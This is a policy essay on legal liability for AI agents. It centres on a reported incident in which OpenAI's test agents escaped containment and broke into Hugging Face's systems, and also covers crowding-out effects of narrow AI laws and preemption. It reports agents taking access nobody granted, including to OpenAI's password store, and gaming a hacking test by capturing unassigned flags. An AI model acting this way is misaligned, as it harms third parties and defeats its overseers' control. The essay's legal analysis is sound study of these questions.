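Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. The bill would raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive*, 2025). Offenders who used AI would face maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years. Mail and wire fraud already carry up to 20 years, and bank fraud up to 30, so the bill would raise fines more than it would lengthen sentences. It would also criminalize using AI to impersonate federal officials (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025).

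Three other bills overlap with it:

- The AI Fraud Accountability Act would ban digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud.
- The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would ban the use of AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud, and would require callers and texters to disclose an AI that imitates a human.
- The QUIET Act would require disclosure in robocalls that use AI and raise some penalties for impersonating people with AI by voice or text.

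None of the four bills had moved beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills. The only enacted law on the list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate deepfakes. Any of the four that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse.

There is a reasonable case for heavier penalties. One person with a voice-cloning tool can target far more victims than one person with a telephone, so the gain from the crime has grown and the old penalty may no longer outweigh it. But the new penalties and offences depend largely on there being a human fraudster. If a misaligned system cloned an executive's voice to get a password out of an employee, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who intended the fraud.

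### What hacking law requires

Most crimes consist of a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that American criminal statutes usually require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not necessarily of the law against it. For some crimes it is enough that the defendant was reckless, or consciously disregarded a serious risk.

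The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, go through the offences that might fit the July attack. A person commits a crime by:

- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
- accessing one with intent to defraud;
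- knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage;
- intentionally accessing one without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result.

The agents' acts, taken alone, fit the first offence well, because they entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and took private data. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that anyone who replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would be reading an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him alongside several lawyers who doubt that a charge would succeed.

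Ohm's substitution matters legally because American courts attribute to a company the acts and intentions of employees working on its behalf, and an AI agent is not an employee. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

A charge is harder to bring because the Justice Department instructs prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

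Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might be reckless if it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside world. This is a fair description of recklessness, but the fourth offence requires recklessness only about the damage. The access must still be intentional, and it is hard to name anyone at OpenAI who intended it. Cohen and colleagues cite a case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged a car's systems, but Porsche had meant to send that update.

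Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, makes a different argument, that only the first company this happened to could claim not to have known that its agents might do it. There was some warning even before July. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the May paper, co-written by OpenAI employees, that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. In that paper, GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the tokens that prove a successful break-in, but only 120 counted, because it had captured the other 90 by exploiting flaws it had not been assigned.

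That result made cheating foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence that anybody expected an attack on another company. The Justice Department's instructions call for awareness of a particular intrusion while it is happening. A developer who knows that its agents may someday break in somewhere does not necessarily have that awareness.

Prosecutors have sometimes charged people over dangers they knew about and did not control. Just Security recounts that Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents.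 A developer whose agents kept escaping would increasingly resemble Knoller, but these prosecutions were possible because homicide law punishes recklessness. Hacking law has no general offence of recklessly letting a program break into somebody's computer.

### The Morris worm and the gap in British law

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped from the lab. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the self-replicating program in November 1988. He meant it only as a measurement, but it brought thousands of computers to a halt. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

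Morris had argued that he never meant to do damage, but the court held that prosecutors needed to prove only that he meant to access the computers without authorisation. Nobody planned the harm in either case, but the cases differ on access. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI set its models to attack practice targets and made a poor attempt to keep them off the open internet.

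British prosecutors would face a similar problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and no person seems to have intended that here. The firm sees a possible gap in the law over whether, and when, negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be a crime. Such an offence would cover the July attack only if "release" were defined broadly, because the most active model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to publish.

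No prosecutor appears to have brought a criminal charge over the attack. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reported none as of 13 October, and the actions that have come to light since are civil suits and investigations. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritize hacking cases involving AI. But his order refers to people who use AI to break into computers illegally, so it has the same difficulty when nobody decided to break in.

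### Civil suits and a proposed new crime

Civil law gives courts more room to act, because they can order a company to change its conduct without finding anyone guilty of a crime. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, alleging a breach of the state's anti-hacking statute. The nonprofit wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, but is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

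The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on AB 316, a recent California law that stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the systems or caused the access. The nonprofit still has to prove that allegation, including OpenAI's knowledge, because AB 316 only removes a defense.

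California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that avoid much of this difficulty. In his suit of 16 November, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

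Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. How well the fine deters depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. A fine for each of 80 failed tests would come to $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice, but a fine for each misled user could be enormous. The court order might matter more than either.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Mills's summary, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or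 had reason to know, what its system could do.

The legal test for developers would put the penalty on someone who can respond to it. Suppose a company thinks an internal test has a 1% chance of ending in a break-in, and that better containment would cost $2 million. With a $20 million penalty for a break-in, the expected cost is $200,000, which is less than the price of containment. With a $500 million penalty, the expected cost is $5 million, and a rational company buys the containment. The company must also expect the authorities to find out about the break-in, which is far from certain for an internal test.

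The Hawley–Murphy bill is mostly a broader mechanism under the three questions used to sort AI laws: a break-in triggers liability, the developer has to prevent it, and no one has to have intended harm. However, the bill covers only hacking, and like any penalty, it comes too late for an irreversible loss of control.

Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much even for hacking, because laws like the CFAA are meant to apply regardless of the technology used. The politics are also difficult, since Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

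### Regulating uses or development

The gap in hacking law would matter much less if dangerous conduct always began with a user. The popular view that government should regulate what people do with AI, and not how companies develop it, rests on roughly that assumption.

The most careful version comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They offer their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat it.

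One argument about misuse is that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, because the difference lies in what the sender does with the email. Defences therefore work better downstream of the model, for example in the software that screens incoming mail.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems power gradually, letting a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at smaller ones. A tendency to misread its goals should therefore show up while the stakes are low. They prefer policies that make society resilient to whatever goes wrong, and they warn that drastic measures based on a fear of superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

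This position is more moderate than the slogan suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support adverse event reporting and whistleblower protections, both of which can apply to a developer before it releases anything. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument also doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, gives similar advice. Its *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* considers 28 concerns and recommends AI-specific regulation for only four, one of which is fraud and identity theft. It argues that most of the rest need general laws, non-regulatory measures or nothing new. Data breaches, for instance, happened long before chatbots, so ITIF wants Congress to regulate breaches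 at every company. It recommends non-regulatory policies, such as research funding and industry standards, for both cyberattacks and "superintelligent" AI.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies, has also urged lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development. It stands to gain if those companies avoid compliance costs. This financial interest does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to judge the argument by the academics' version.

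In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue that governments should regulate AI systems themselves as well as particular applications. Medical and banking regulators may each do their jobs well and still miss a fault in a model that both hospitals and banks use. Some dangers, including a system whose aims differ from its makers', come from the technology rather than from any one application.

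Both camps can accept laws against fraud and some duties on companies. They disagree about whether dangerous behaviour can arise before anyone puts a system to use. A government loses little by waiting for a harmful use before it acts, unless such behaviour can arise earlier, in which case rules that begin with the user take effect too late.

### What happened before any customer was involved

The Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, is strong evidence that it can. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another claim from Bonta's complaint, that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. The complaint comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, but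 the number is OpenAI's own. "Lost control" here means something much milder than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

Nor was it only OpenAI. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests, two had not noticed, as Cohen and colleagues report.

The failures in these cases came to light early, while people could still contain them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. But their argument assumes that a system has only as much power as people have decided to give it, and OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

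A defender of the doctrine could answer that a test is a use. OpenAI was using its models to measure their hacking skills, and a law on harmful uses might hold it responsible for the result. This reading is sensible, and the Hawley–Murphy bill's liability for "operators" works roughly this way. But accepting it means abandoning much of the doctrine, because a rule about internal tests applies to a company while it is developing a model. The reading may also not cover training, where OpenAI's trouble began in May.

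The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, gives the fullest reply from critics of heavy regulation in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complicated system will produce sooner or later, however careful its operators are. The foundation argues that Americans should expect and even welcome incidents like this one. It considers the Morris worm a lucky warning because a domestic accident led institutions to prepare for the malicious attacks that came later.

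The history supports the foundation's point about learning, but people can learn only from accidents they hear about. Anthropic found its three cases when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and it could have kept them to itself. The argument from normal accidents is therefore a good reason to require incident reports. It also depends on each accident being small enough to recover from.

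## Why passing a narrow law might make a broader one less likely, or more

Requiring developers to report incidents in internal testing would take a law that applies whether or not anyone intends harm. Most AI laws so far are narrower. If a legislature starts with a narrow law, such as a criminal law on deepfakes or a labelling rule, it may become less willing to pass a broader one (crowding out) or more willing (spillover).

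A narrow law's effect on a broader one is the chance that the broader law passes if the narrow one passes, minus the chance that it passes if the narrow one fails, in the same legislature at the same time. California has enacted many narrow AI laws and the broader SB 53, but this doesn't by itself show that the narrow laws helped SB 53 pass, because legislators who are keen to regulate AI tend to pass both kinds.

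The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the narrow law would do 10 units of good and the broader law 100, and that the broader law has a 30% chance of passing if the narrow one fails.

| Chance of the broader law if the narrow one passes | Change | Good done by the narrow law | Expected effect through the broader law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −15 points | +10 | −15 | −5 |
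| 20% | −10 points | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 25% | −5 points | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| 35% | +5 points | +10 | +5 | +15 |

If the narrow law would do a tenth as much good as the broader one, it is worth passing even if it makes the broader law less likely, as long as the broader law's chance of passing falls by less than 10 percentage points.

Whether a narrow law is worth passing depends heavily on how much good the broader law would do. Someone who fears loss of control more might value the broader law at 1,000 units, in which case a drop of just over one percentage point in its chance of passing would cancel out the narrow law's benefits. No study of legislatures could reliably detect so small a change. But the same person should also think that a one-point rise would double the narrow law's value, so greatly fearing loss of control is not in itself a reason to oppose narrow laws.

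A narrow law can also crowd out a broader one by delaying it. Suppose the broader law would do its 100 units of good evenly over the next five years, and the narrow law would only postpone it by one year. The expected loss is 30% of 20 units, or 6, so the narrow law is still worthwhile. A narrow federal law can do more direct damage if it overrides broader state laws (preemption), but crowding out can happen without a preemption clause.

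### Time, staff and money

Legislators cannot take up every problem they hear about. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) reviews research on agenda setting, the process by which a few problems get serious attention. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on a subject usually changes little for years and then a great deal in a short burst. If AI policy follows that pattern, a legislature that uses one burst to address deepfakes may wait a long time for the next.

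Some older studies that Cairney and Zahariadis cite describe powerful groups deliberately keeping an important dispute off the agenda by filling the debate with lesser ones. An AI company that opposed compulsory testing could support a deepfake bill to keep testing off the agenda. It could also support the bill because it dislikes deepfakes, so its support would be weak evidence of its motives.

Congress has little time. The DEFIANCE Act was still waiting for a House vote ten months after the Senate passed it, though the delay may have other causes. But the attention legislators give to AI can grow, and American state legislators nearly doubled their output of AI bills in a single year. A narrow bill that hardly anyone opposes also needs little debate.

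A shortage of staff may be more serious. Governments need people to draft a new law, write the detailed rules and enforce it, and few officials know much about AI. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the EU's ban on nudifying tools when the ban took effect. Advocacy groups have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a group that spends a legislative session on labels has less time to work on safety plans.

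Cairney and Zahariadis explain that proposals needing fewer new resources tend to attract wider support, and that officials find it easier to use existing law than to change it significantly. Once a narrow law exists, officials may therefore prefer to stretch it to cover new problems. Stretching it takes the place of a better law if the narrow one cannot cover those problems, as when people hope to apply a labelling rule to an agent's actions during internal use.

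### Reassuring the public

The political scientist Murray Edelman asked in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) why people often stay quiet about the regulation of business even when they have an interest in it. Some are indifferent or think that nothing can be done. Others are satisfied, whether by tangible benefits or by symbols suggesting that somebody has suppressed a threat. Edelman believed political scientists had paid too little attention to the symbols. A more recent book, *Symbolic policy*, examines how leaders used symbols to reassure people after the 2015 terrorist attacks in France and during the first year of Covid-19 in Europe.

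A televised signing of an AI law could have the same effect. A law that covered only intimate pictures could help victims, but voters who were uneasy about AI in general might hear that Congress had acted, wrongly assume it had addressed their concerns, and stop pressing for more.

But there is some evidence that voters see AI as more than one worry, which would give them less reason to feel safe from all its dangers when Congress acts on one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, analysed how people in the United States and Britain rated various dangers. Answers about existential risks, such as AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, formed a separate group from answers about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation.

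The respondents also thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. If few voters were demanding a law on loss of control, a deepfake law could not have reduced that demand much. But Hoes and Gilardi collected their answers in 2024, and the events of 2026 may have given the public more specific fears.

### When the first shock settles the argument

People who want AI policies that have little support today often expect a shocking event to change legislators' minds. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, warns that the first such event may involve a harm those policies don't address. Developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first to occur may be a lesser one that nobody in AI policy had prepared for.

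Deepfakes are one of his two main examples, along with job losses. A convincing fake statement from a senior official might cause a stock market panic, or people might blame fake videos for an election result. The remedies would be fairly simple, such as rules for platforms and teaching people to distrust videos. But legislators would have formed their opinions of AI while dealing with fake videos, and by the next shock they would already have taken sides and passed laws.

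Leicht compares this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. France saw the threat in time but prepared for the wrong kind of attack, and in 1940 German forces went around the line. He expects "at the very best" one AI Maginot Line, so it matters a great deal where legislators build it.

Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a policy monopoly helps explain how opinions could become fixed. Such a monopoly determines both how people define an issue and who has access to the decisions, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). If Congress treats AI as a problem of fake pictures, it will mostly hear from prosecutors, platforms and victims, and may not hear from engineers who know how to contain an AI agent.

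Leicht's argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies, and he doesn't compare cases in which the first shock was narrow with cases in which it was broad. It also concerns the first shock rather than the first law. If a deepfake scandal has already convinced legislators that AI is mainly a problem of fake pictures, voting down the deepfake bill will not change their minds. The bill itself could therefore have little effect on later laws even if Leicht is right about the scandal.

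The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts somewhat against the strongest version of Leicht's claim. More than a year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act, senators still held a hearing on the attack, and two of them proposed making developers liable for hacking by their agents. Leicht had also expected investigators to discover AI's part in a major cyberattack only after public attention had moved on, but Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent in its first announcement. A hearing and a bill are much less than a law, but they show that legislators who have dealt with deepfakes can still take up a different danger.

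### How a first success can help the next

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US federal government in the 1980s, gave the best-known account of why a proposal succeeds when it does. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain, three things that develop separately must come together: a problem that has people's attention, a workable solution, and politicians with both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

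Kingdon also thought that a major change in one area could lead to changes in related ones, which he called spillover. In Zahariadis's summary, quoted in Hudson's *Spill over*, advocates use the coalition that won the first fight in the next one. Deepfake laws could be a starting point, because they have brought together victims, parents, women's groups and legislators of both parties. But a new crime with a two-year sentence may be too small to count as a major change.

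A narrow bill can help advocates of broader rules even before it passes. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how American advocates attach their favourite proposals to other bills already moving through Congress. The EU's ban on nudifying tools became law similarly, as an addition to a pending amendment. Supporters of incident reporting could try to add it to a popular bill on deepfakes or fraud. Cairney and Zahariadis also cite research suggesting that advocates do better with "salami tactics", which means winning a large change in small steps. A narrow law could be the first step.

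To deal with badly timed shocks, Leicht recommends that people who work on the most advanced AI ally with unions, AI ethicists and others who worry about nearer harms. A shock in any of these areas would then bring in people who also understand the larger dangers. On that view, safety advocates might gain allies by helping to pass a deepfake law.

Some evidence suggests that nearer harms attract more people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine rapid growth in AI's abilities, and see no connection with their own lives. People become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships or mental health. This supports the first step of the coalition argument, that such issues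 draw people in, but not the second, that those people will then campaign for rules on internal testing.

The second step may be harder. A business that shares Andreessen Horowitz's view of regulation can help pass a criminal law on deepfakes and then oppose the next bill because it puts duties on developers. Parents who campaigned against nudifying apps would not necessarily oppose safety rules, but they might stop campaigning once they had won.

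Enforcing a narrow law can also teach agencies skills they could use to enforce a broader one. Experience judging safeguards against nudifying would help the AI Office somewhat in judging a plan for preventing loss of control. Prosecutors who trace deepfakes to the people who made them learn much less that would help them inspect a developer. Agencies are therefore more likely to gain relevant skills from a narrow law that puts duties on developers than from one that punishes users.

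### What is ready when a crisis comes

After a crisis, legislators often have to act before anyone has time to design a new system. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) ask what makes a crisis produce lasting rules. They conclude that crises seldom create new ways of governing and more often put existing ones to use.

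The three main cases had different results. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond, and major reforms followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules for banks. WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new cybersecurity centre coordinated the response, and the government strengthened its arrangements afterwards. Little new international regulation followed, because no international body had the authority or a prepared plan. Covid-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, but it also led to no strong international system. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments disagreed about the origins of the disease.

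The Chatham House report recommends drafting AI agreements in advance, in separate parts that governments can adapt to whatever crisis occurs. Its example of a prepared draft is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had led work on a complete text years before there was enough political support, so governments could agree relatively quickly once the support arrived.

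The Grok scandal fits this account. According to Just Security, major governments responded within days, but each used its own laws and timetable, and Grok could still make sexual deepfakes for users in some countries. Governments had no channel for a rapid joint response to harm from AI unless it fell into an older category such as cybercrime, which already has a treaty.

A prepared bill has an advantage after a crisis, whether or not it is the best one. The kill-switch bill appeared only a day after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so its sponsors had probably written much of it already. Passing a narrow law could therefore make a broader one either less or more likely. If the people who could have drafted a safety law spent the year on watermarks, no bill may be ready when a model escapes. But if the narrow law created an office with technical staff and the power to demand information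 from developers, a broader law could build on it.

Chatham House's evidence is limited because it comes from a few cases chosen for their variety and mainly concerns agreements among governments. A national legislature can pass a law without persuading China or setting up an international body. The general point about drafts probably still applies, since Cairney and Zahariadis report much the same about domestic politics, where solutions take years to develop and attention can move on before anyone has started on one.

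### Does a mild measure reduce support for a tougher one?

The most direct experimental evidence for crowding out comes from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities asked Americans to imagine they were policymakers considering climate measures. The tougher measure was usually a $40 tax on each ton of carbon emissions. The milder one was a "nudge" that would enroll households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Some participants were offered only the tax, while others could approve the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers varied which measure people considered first.

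The table gives the share who approved the tougher measure, whether or not they also approved the nudge. For retirement savings, the tougher measure was an expansion of social security and the nudge was automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

| Test | People compared | Tougher measure alone or first | With the nudge available or first | Significant at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
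| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax with an energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax with a retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
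| Social security, policy-school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tougher measure was lower when the nudge was available or came first, in every test except the one with an unrelated nudge. The average effect across the environmental tests was about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. The effect also appeared among public policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy.

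The final experiment also tested two ways to remove the effect. When the researchers told people that the nudge would do little about total emissions, 72% approved the tax even though they had considered the nudge first. When the researchers instead explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, 73% approved it. Both figures were slightly above the 70% approval among people who considered the tax first. Telling people that the nudge would do little hardly reduced support for the nudge, which was 79%, compared with 82% among those who weren't told.

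If the same is true of AI, a legislator who sponsors a deepfake law could reduce crowding out by saying plainly that the law does nothing about systems that act against their developers' wishes. Such statements may not always work so well. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, note that earlier attempts to influence people's attitudes with evidence of a policy's effectiveness had mixed results.

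The retirement nudge may be the most useful comparison for AI law. It did not reduce support for a carbon tax, presumably because nobody thought that a savings plan would help the climate. A law against deepfakes may look equally unrelated to loss of control. Output filters, or any narrow bill that its sponsors call an "AI safety act", are probably more likely to reduce support for a broader law, since voters could easily think they address the same problem.

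Costs make the comparison less exact. The researchers think the nudge appealed to people partly because they hoped it would spare them an expensive tax. Voters would not pay directly for a developer's safety tests, so they have less reason to prefer a mild substitute. Legislators might have more reason, because a broader law could lose them the support of AI companies, and a narrow one would still let them tell voters they had acted.

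### Later research on mild and tough policies

A mild measure can also make a tough one easier to accept if both are in the same package. *Economic and behavioural policy coupling has divergent effects on electric vehicle adoption* reports a study, using four national samples, of packages that combined carbon taxes with climate labels. Among liberals, the predicted chance of supporting a package fell from 57% with no tax to 25% with a high tax, but only to 33% if the package also included a compulsory label. Among conservatives, it fell from 65% to 18%, but only to 26% with the label.

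The label recovered eight percentage points in each group, a useful gain but much less than the tax had lost. This result does not contradict the nudge experiments, in which people could choose the mild measure by itself. It suggests that supporters of broader AI rules would do better to put those rules in the same bill as popular narrow ones than to let the narrow ones pass first.

Evidence from a law that took effect is more encouraging for spillover. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support* (2019) surveyed the same people over six months. People in England whose support for the charge grew also tended to become more supportive of possible charges on plastic bottles and excessive packaging. The paper reports no similar link with a higher fuel tax. The study was not an experiment, so growing concern about waste may explain both changes. But the pattern fits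 the idea that a successful law builds support most easily for similar measures. A law on deepfakes might therefore do more to build support for a law on voice cloning, which is much more like it, than for one on containing agents.

Reviews of related research give little reason to expect a strong effect in either direction. A meta-analysis of 38 experimental studies (26,613 participants) tested whether encouraging people to do one green thing affects what else they do for the environment. It found strong evidence of no spillover on behaviour and weak evidence of no spillover on intentions. Those studies are only loosely relevant because they mostly concern people's own habits, not their support for laws.

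Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, offers four guidelines for promoting green habits without weakening support for climate policy. The paper advises campaigners to choose actions that make a large difference, describe their effects accurately, choose actions similar to the policies they want, and present these actions as steps towards a larger goal. Applied to AI, the guidelines favour a narrow law that requires developers to test their safeguards over one that only punishes users, as long as its sponsors present it as a first step.

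### Does concern about one AI danger reduce concern about another?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that AI safety advocates' talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

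As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. One sign of distraction appeared in the second, where the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the third, that rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

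*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the general lesson in its title. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They do not show that passing narrow laws leaves broader ones just as likely, because they tested whether attention to extreme risks reduces concern about present harms, not the reverse. The participants also read about dangers, not about a government that had dealt with one, and Edelman's argument depends on the reassurance people feel after a government has acted.

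In a closer test, researchers would tell half of the participants that Congress had just passed a deepfake law, then ask everyone whether developers should have to test their models for loss of control. Even a clear result would only show an effect on opinion, not on legislation. A senator might be just as worried about loss of control after voting for a deepfake law, but the committee might have no time for another AI bill that year.

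## Overriding state laws and trading one rule for another

Congress can also end a broader state law directly, even in the same bill that creates a narrow federal one. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from enforcing their own rules on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption matters for loss of control because California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI (the most powerful models), as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, while Congress has passed nothing similar.

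### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

Congress usually overrides state laws with an express clause listing what states may not regulate. A savings clause then lists the state laws that survive. Even without an express clause, a court may hold that a federal law displaces a state one, for instance because nobody could obey both.

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have given developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents. California allows the same time, but New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If the federal rule were a floor, a developer would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, New York's deadline would no longer apply and developers in every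 state would have 15 days.

Suppose a federal bill makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, bars states from enforcing any law on how companies develop AI models, and preserves state laws on deepfakes and child safety. A deepfake victim in California would lose no protection and might gain a little. But California could no longer require developers to publish safety plans or to report when a model evades its controls, and no federal requirement would replace these.

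The bill would end the state duty to report incidents on the day it took effect, even if nine in ten voters favoured such reports. Suppose the new crime does 10 units of good and the state laws on developers were doing 40. The bill then causes a certain net loss of 30 units, whereas a narrow law that merely distracts legislators only lowers the chance of a future benefit.

The savings clause also affects who will oppose the override. Parents' groups and state prosecutors will fight one that threatens the laws they care about. Once the bill spares those laws, they have much less reason to fight for a frontier law they may never have heard of.

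### The moratorium and the executive order

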